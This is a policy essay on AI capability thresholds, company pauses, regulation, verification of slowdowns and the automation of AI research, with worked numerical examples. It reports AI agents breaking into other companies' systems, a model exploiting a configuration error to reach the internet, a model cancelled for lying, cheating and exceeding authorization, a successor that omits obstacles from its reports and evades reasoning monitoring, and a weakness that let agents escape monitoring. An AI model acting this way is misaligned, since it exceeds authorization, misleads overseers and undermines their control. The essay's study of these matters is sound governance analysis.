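A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires a specific action. OpenAI has used thresholds in its Preparedness Framework since December 2023. For cyber attacks it has a High level and a stricter Critical one. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

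- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy similarly required the company to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model passed a certain level of capability, for example in biology.

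Rules that require stronger safeguards above a capability threshold create a distinct decision point even when capability rises steadily. Suppose each model scores 5 points higher than the last and the threshold is 100. A model at 98 and its successor at 103 differ no more than any other consecutive pair, but the developer can release the first with its usual safeguards and has to build stronger ones before releasing the second. Someone then has to decide whether the new safeguards are good enough.

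An AI system can still be released after it crosses a threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later. The company had concluded that its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but no measurement shows when protections become sufficient.

A model's capabilities can also change greatly from one version to the next without crossing a threshold. OpenAI tested how often its models could turn recently disclosed browser flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in 53.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Both models are labelled Critical, but OpenAI still tightened its restrictions.

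### When the tests give no clear answer

These rules work best if a test clearly shows when a model has crossed a threshold, and tests seldom do. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it explained why it had rewritten its policy. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because developers had more powerful models by the time such studies ended.

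In the earlier example, the threshold is 100 and a new model arrives every four months. If the tests can be wrong by 10 points either way, the company can't rule out a crossing once a model scores 90, and it can't be sure of one until a model scores 110. Going from 90 to 110 takes four more models, or 16 months. Two companies with the same threshold could therefore act 16 months apart if one acts as soon as a crossing is possible and the other waits until it is certain.

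OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it had concluded that the model was Critical. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule this out. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all uses of the model that involved software tools. On 18 August it still wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. On 1 September it wrote that it now believed Astra did.

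More testing had taken place in between. Astra scored 100% on one existing test, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways past the defenses of both. OpenAI had imposed many of the restrictions by the time of the firm finding, 25 days after the first announcement.

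Even OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical depends on judgement, because the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". When the security firm Irregular tested the model, it exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software. But according to Infobae, no model could break into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Somebody who read "well-protected" more strictly might have hesitated to give that rating.

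Anthropic had similar trouble with a threshold for AI that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every clearly stronger model.

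Anthropic had to clarify in April that a later threshold, for AI that doubles the rate of progress, referred to progress in what AI can do, not to researchers' productivity. The difference could matter a lot, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

### What companies withdrew in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, so it suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, includes the log of a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The model answered just before 6:58 pm Pacific time, but at 6:59 the script received an error recommending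 an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, as Willison also records. Customers using the model through the big cloud companies had to wait longer, so restoring access took longer than removing it. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal, because Anthropic had added safeguards and changed who had access.

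This was an easy case, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on it. Suppose that each month, 5% of the businesses that can still manage without a model become dependent on it. About 0.5% would be dependent after three days, and about 71% after two years. The company could still switch the model off within a minute, but most of the harm would fall on its customers.

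In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but gave no total. Its ongoing monitoring of models takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

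The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems and fixed the flaws they found.

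Developers can stop a run in time only if they notice that something is wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that they had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

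In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Four weeks earlier, the company had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far, so behaviour evidently doesn't always improve steadily as ability does.

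The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was more likely to leave out obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI had withdrawn one model but still planned to release more capable ones.

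On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will use the extra six weeks to move staff to safety work and better protect its weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular danger had prompted the delay and that setbacks in model launches had been costly. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices like these, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

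These training delays lasted two weeks, 11 days and six weeks. A leading model typically keeps first place for about seven weeks, so the companies may have delayed only as long as they could without falling too far behind. These delays don't show whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors continued.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic used to commit to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, rather than leaving any delay to its own discretion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The company dropped this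 pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade others that a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the research institute RAND had judged that nobody could yet meet the highest standard for protecting model weights from the most capable states. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

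Any company could use that last argument, including the ones Anthropic is worried about. Anthropic tries to deal with this by promising to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are worse.

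Neither situation looks likely soon. The leading models are only weeks apart, and a company can't see what its competitors have not released. Two companies that both made the second promise might also each wait for the other to go first. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a reasonable cost, which could start the process. But it doesn't promise to delay in the meantime.

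Anthropic could easily withdraw the pledge because it had written the pledge for itself. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. By May 2026 the policy had gone through eight versions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old rule a "binary trigger" and quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The old policy was less binding than that, because the people it bound could change it themselves.

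Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it paused in November. Dropping the pledge didn't prevent a pause, but it left outsiders with less reason to expect one. The company may still write a new rule, since its October roadmap included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Thresholds apply to one model at a time, so a company could pass every check and still move faster than it can learn from the results.

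### Which of the four acts are decision points?

Starting a training run does not look like a decisive choice at present, because OpenAI stopped and restarted its runs within weeks. It could be decisive for later models that could take control, because the start of the run might be the last safe chance to stop them.

A company can easily withdraw a hosted release, and a competitor is likely to offer something similar soon. But the company can't undo other people's reactions to the release. ChatGPT's popularity led European legislators to reconsider their draft AI law, and they would hardly have forgotten ChatGPT if OpenAI had taken it offline a month later.

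When a model becomes part of services that people depend on, the result may be important and very hard to undo. This happens through thousands of separate decisions by customers, so no identifiable group chooses it, but each customer can still choose whether to keep another way of doing the work.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest candidate for a decision point, because a few people choose the date and nobody can reverse the result. If the developer of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, discovered a dangerous ability in it, the company could publish a warning or a safer version. But it couldn't cut off every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or make existing copies refuse more requests.

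Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model proves much more useful to attackers than its tests suggested, and that in that case it does one unit of harm a week. If a company hosts the model, notices the problem after four weeks and switches it off, the expected harm is 0.2 units. If the company has published the weights, the harm continues until the model is obsolete, and if that takes two years, the expected harm is 5.2 units.

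Even so, the release may not be decisive. If a rival would have released an equally dangerous model eight weeks later, the first company has added only eight weeks of harm, or 0.4 units. Open models also help researchers and businesses that can't afford closed ones or don't want to depend on a company that could cut them off, as happened to Fable 5's users.

But if the rival reasons the same way, both companies publish and the world suffers the full 5.2 units. An agreement not to publish would matter far more than either release, and the companies would have to reach it before either company publishes.

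## When do laws and agreements fix a course?

Governments can impose limits that competing companies would struggle to agree on among themselves. But legislatures tend to leave their rules alone for years and then change a great deal at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this pattern in 1993 and called it punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. Legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time, and committees, parties and interest groups can block most changes. Pressure for change therefore builds up until a problem seems urgent enough for legislators to act on it.

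Suppose the gap between a law and what a technology requires grows by 1 unit a year, and legislators close the gap once it reaches 10. The law stays the same for nine years and changes by 10 units in the tenth, although the gap grew at a constant rate. A scandal that briefly lowers the legislators' threshold to 8 has no effect in year 4. In year 8, the same scandal leads them to close the whole gap, and most people would probably call it the cause.

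### The evidence from budgets

Budgets are a good test of the theory because governments set them every year and record the results in money. Breunig (2006) reports that in Denmark the median change in a programme's funding between 1985 and 1986 was 1.4%. In the same year the government cut funding for energy and environment by more than 20% and raised it for foreign affairs and justice by 13%.

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) reports the same pattern in many Western democracies. Yearly budget changes there follow a power function, in which frequency falls with size much more slowly than in a bell curve. A change of at least four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of at least two in a bell curve, but might be only four or eight times rarer under a power function.

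In an invented country, the budgets of nine-tenths of programmes typically change by about 2% a year, and those of the other tenth by about 20%. The table shows what to look for in the data by comparing this country with one whose budget changes have the same overall spread but follow a single bell curve.

| Size of the yearly change | Single bell curve | Invented country |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 24% of programmes | 62% of programmes |
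| 2% to 20% | 76% | 35% |
| Over 20% | 0.2% | 3% |

The invented country has more tiny changes, more huge ones and far fewer in between. Researchers treat this shape as characteristic of punctuated equilibrium. Epp and Baumgartner removed several possible artefacts from US federal budget figures and found that the overall shape hardly changed (*How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*).

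However, most of these studies pool yearly changes and ignore their order, so they show that governments sometimes make very large changes, but not that a long quiet period came first. Most of the data also come from Western democracies, so they are a weaker guide to how China might change course. A large change also need not last. A government that cuts a budget by 20% can restore it the next year with a 25% rise. To know whether a rule on AI fixes a course, we also need to know who could undo it.

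### How hard today's AI rules are to undo

Rules that one official can make alone are the easiest to undo. The US controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, complains that the United States is building its AI governance through executive power, with no treaty, charter or vote. A president can make rules this way within days, and the next president can reverse them just as quickly.

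The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing is voluntary and no court can enforce the accord, so a company can leave by ceasing to comply. But the accord may affect what companies do. Amodei wrote in November that it recommends steps similar to his own proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

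State laws are harder to undo, because a legislature has to vote to repeal them. The Decoder describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency measures that make developers disclose more about their models without limiting what they build. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026. An act of Congress could override all three. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Amodei opposes any broad federal override.

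The European Union's AI Act should be the hardest of these rules to change, since the European Parliament and the member states must both agree. But in July 2026 they agreed to delay its duties on high-risk uses of AI, about eight months after the European Commission proposed the change. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Although legislators reopened the law to loosen it, they also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery.

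The Act's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August. The Commission can now demand information from developers, order them to withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers were probably not postponed along with the duties for high-risk systems partly because preparations for them were further along. The Commission had argued that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, whereas most large developers had already agreed to follow a code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies also had little reason to adapt to the high-risk duties before they applied, which made those duties easier to postpone.

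| Rule | What it takes to undo it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 | The Department of Commerce lifts them | 18 days in 2026 |
| White House accord | A company stops following it | No time at all |
| State transparency laws | The state repeals its law, or Congress overrides every state | Usually months or years |
| EU AI Act | The Parliament and the member states amend it | About eight months in 2026 |

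Governments can also undo a rule without a vote by failing to enforce it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, that the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the whole AI Act.

The obstacles that make a law hard to repeal also make a new law hard to pass. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the US government block dangerous models, which the company said would go beyond current law and the bills before Congress. As long as Congress does nothing, companies remain free to release such models unless officials find another tool, as they did with Fable 5.

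None of these rules limits how fast AI improves. In a letter published in September, the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws wrote that coordinated efforts to set the pace were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### What an agreement needs before anyone signs it

The July break-in by OpenAI's agents hit at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI so society had time to adapt. But no company or country wants to slow down alone.

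Employees of the leading companies responded later that month with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but did not ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes a need for tools that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

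Negotiators can only ban what each side can detect the other doing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Governments did not agree to ban underground tests until 1996, and that ban has still not come into force, so better detection is not always enough.

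The same article points out that the arms agreements of the 1970s capped missiles, which satellites could count, whereas nobody can yet measure how fast AI is improving itself. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. Governments would need records of who owns the chips, devices that report how those chips are used, and inspectors whom both sides accept.

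Suppose engineers need two years to design a tamper-resistant meter and get it into new chips. As in the earlier example of a ban on chips, companies double their purchases every year and each chip lasts five years. Metered chips would then provide 52% of the world's computing power one year after they go on sale, and 90% after three years. A government that starts work in 2027 would reach 90% in 2032, and one that waits for a crisis in 2029 would reach it in 2034. If companies bought the same amount every year, metered chips would take four and a half years to reach 90% after going on sale, instead of three. The remaining 10% could still be enough for a secret project. If the agreement banned new chips before the meters were ready, hardly any metered chips would ever enter use.

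Governments could get some assurance sooner by inspecting large sites or monitoring the data that goes in and out. That requires permission, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China could accept outside access to its model weights and training.

A government's task is much easier at home, where it can send inspectors and take companies to court. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the United States could already make its companies slow down with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The group spent less than a week developing its proposals and calls them unpolished. But if the group is right, the long lead times apply mainly to agreements between rivals.

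Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, tried to begin with what a company could do at once. He proposed three steps in September:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
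3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. The evaluators can check what happens inside Anthropic, but not inside a Chinese company that has not let them in.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is the economists' argument that waiting is useful only if people learn in the meantime. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.

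In an essay, Amodei asked democracies to slow down while using export controls to keep China behind. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Trump did not, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal.

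The New Indian Express describes a model of such a race by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four cases, the leader wants to pause, but the country behind would use the pause to overtake it. This changes if the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not if its chips are cut off. By this reasoning, sharing evidence about accidents with China would do more to bring about an agreement than tighter export controls.

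### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper in March, before the summer's incidents. They think binding global rules are close to impossible for now because the United States and China each put national advantage first and international bodies cannot enforce anything. In their view, rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They point to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and to the stricter bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

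They also examine two crises that led to less change. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted hospitals across England, until a researcher stopped it by buying an internet domain name. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed, because no international body had the authority or a plan. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed one another.

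They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if it harms all the major powers alike, if its cause is clear, if suitable institutions already exist, and if someone has the authority to act quickly. A government can't choose the first two, but it can prepare the others. They recommend that governments:

- draft treaties that they can adapt and adopt quickly, including agreed limits on unacceptable risks;
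- give public AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, with powers that start under conditions set in advance;
- invest in monitoring, shutdown mechanisms and chips that report how they are used;
- set up direct lines between rival governments, and agree how to investigate and explain an incident together.

US officials led the drafting of an amendment to the ozone treaty that would limit a group of refrigerant gases, years before other countries were willing to accept it. When the politics changed in 2016, governments could agree on the limits relatively quickly.

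The Hugging Face attack was a small test of the argument. Within about ten weeks, the US government announced the accord and an incident hotline with China, but no binding limit on AI development. That fits the paper's conditions fairly well. The harm was modest and fell on American companies, so China had little reason to feel equally threatened. Amodei wrote that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

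Vredenburgh's worry about waiting for an accident applies here too, because a crisis bad enough to persuade governments to act might also leave them unable to govern. Governments kept working after Chernobyl, the financial crisis and COVID-19. Wilkinson and colleagues include loss of control over an AI system among the crises that could create an opening for a treaty, but if that loss is permanent, a treaty drafted in advance is of no use.

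Suppose, using invented odds, that of every ten AI incidents, six do too little damage to move governments, three are serious but recoverable, and one is beyond recovery. If drafts, inspectors and chip records are ready, two of the three serious incidents lead to a binding agreement. Otherwise, only one does. If incidents keep coming, the chance of reaching an agreement before an unrecoverable incident is two in three with preparation and one in two without it. Preparation helps considerably, but it still leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster, which is a strong reason not to wait for an incident. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best.

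The odds could be better if small incidents add up. In this section's first example, a scandal that had no effect in year 4 changed the whole law in year 8. A series of recoverable incidents might likewise lead governments to act, as long as AI doesn't become uncontrollable first.

A crisis would also leave little time to consider alternatives, so legislators would probably start from the proposals they already had. In June and July 2026 the heads of the three leading American AI companies each published one, as Görgen describes. Amodei modelled his on aviation safety, with compulsory outside testing and a legal power to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an industry-funded body that would see new models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Altman proposed an American-led international forum. China and 28 other countries founded their own World AI Cooperation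 Organization that July. Any of these could become the starting point for the rules that follow a crisis, including the three proposals from the heads of companies that the rules would govern. Governments can rewrite a draft within weeks, but they can't build up five years of chip records that quickly.

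## Is there a moment when AI research is handed over to AI?

Chip records can show how much computing power a company uses for research, but not whether people still direct that research. The leading AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If this continues, an AI system might one day design and train its successor without human help, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

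Handover means the transfer of decisions to AI systems to the point where people can no longer check, overrule or replace them. Four questions help to tell how far it has gone:

1. Do people still set the goals?
2. Can they check the work?
3. Can they stop it?
4. Could they do without it?

The answers can change at different times. An airline crew using autopilot chooses the destination, watches the instruments and can switch the system off, but pilots who have hardly flown by hand for years might struggle without it. A shop owner who doesn't understand the accounts can still fire the accountant.

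### How much of the work AI does

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an "R&D Automation Index". The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under supervision, so Claude can "lead" a task that a person chose.

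Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and that none of it had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Part of the steep rise may come from the rating scale, because a task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it counts fully toward the share Claude led.

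According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share of code added to the company's main codebase that was written by Claude rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The typical engineer was by then adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

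In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own, up from less than one before June. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

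All these figures are self-reported. The companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, because investors like it to be fast, and reasons to understate it, because their own safety policies require more of them as AI takes over more research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, METR found, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

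Setting goals seems to be the part of research that people are keeping longest. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of research work, high-level planning was still a minimal share. In an Anthropic experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

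Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This makes Claude a useful second opinion for researchers who have gone wrong, but they don't know at the time whether they have.

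### Does AI research now speed itself up?

METR gave the first substantial outside estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic without its AI tools would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

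This was faster than most earlier estimates. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A later Anthropic estimate was 1.7 times. METR's benchmark figure was higher, at 1.9 times, because it included models Anthropic had not released. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one step up with Claude Mythos.

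There are good reasons for caution. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR's own staff disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

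Even a real doubling wouldn't show that AI research can keep accelerating by itself. That depends on whether the speedup from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Suppose a new generation of models takes four months to build, and each generation makes research 20% faster. If each generation also needs 10% more work than the last, the eleventh takes about seven weeks. If each needs 30% more work, the eleventh takes almost nine months, even though AI is helping just as much. The company could hide the slowdown for a while by buying more computing power.

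To tell these cases apart, an analyst would need to know how fast the work is getting harder and what else might slow it down, as well as today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind several times during the review and was not confident. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation rests on about a year of faster progress at one company, which is very little to project from.

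Researchers also remain involved. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly assists them, although The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

### How checking lapses

AI has sped up doing research much more than checking it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

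Suppose a job takes a researcher ten hours, eight to do the work and two to check it. Halving the checking time would save 10% of the total. If agents cut the eight hours of work to 24 minutes, the job takes 2.4 hours, and halving the checking time saves 42%. The incentive to skim therefore grows as agents get faster, even if researchers' standards stay the same.

The amount to read grows too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to follow what the agents were doing, which is sensible but means they see summaries rather than the work itself.

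Companies also use AI to check AI's work. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review. Before letting Claude review alone, a manager would need to know how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss, which the estimate doesn't measure.

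About 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August, according to Mint. An automatic monitor examined each action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looked for suspicious behaviour afterwards. It flagged some 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 to people. Low counts could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss misbehaviour. Anthropic could test the monitors by having some agents misbehave on purpose and counting how many are caught.

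### Stopping, and doing without

Companies can still stop the work, as OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 showed. But stopping work on one model may not stop the research. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power for training Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. A government that ordered a company to stop using AI on one risky project might get a similar result.

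It is harder to know whether companies could do without AI. OpenAI reports that several of its teams held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but fewer people came as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. This makes sense for each post they fill, but junior engineers are the people who would have become experienced reviewers in a few years.

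One Anthropic employee said in May that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". These are two people's remarks, but output figures would not show the loss they describe, because an employee can be very productive while forgetting how to work without AI.

### A team that delegates step by step

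In a hypothetical team of ten researchers, each person spends 20 hours a week reading what the team's agents produce, so the team can read 200 hours' worth a week. The agents' output doubles every four months.

| Date | What the team newly gives to agents | Hours a week needed to read all output | Share the team can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Writing code to the researchers' designs | 50 | All |
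| September 2027 | Designing and running experiments | 200 | All |
| May 2028 | Maintaining the software that monitors and stops other agents | 800 | 25% |
| January 2029 | Ranking projects for the next quarter | 3,200 | 6% |
| September 2029 | Choosing the design and training data of the next model | 12,800 | Under 2% |

After September 2027, the team can no longer check everything, though nobody decided to check less. From May 2028, it doesn't read three-quarters of the changes to its monitoring and shutdown software. The shutdown command probably still works, but the team can't be sure.

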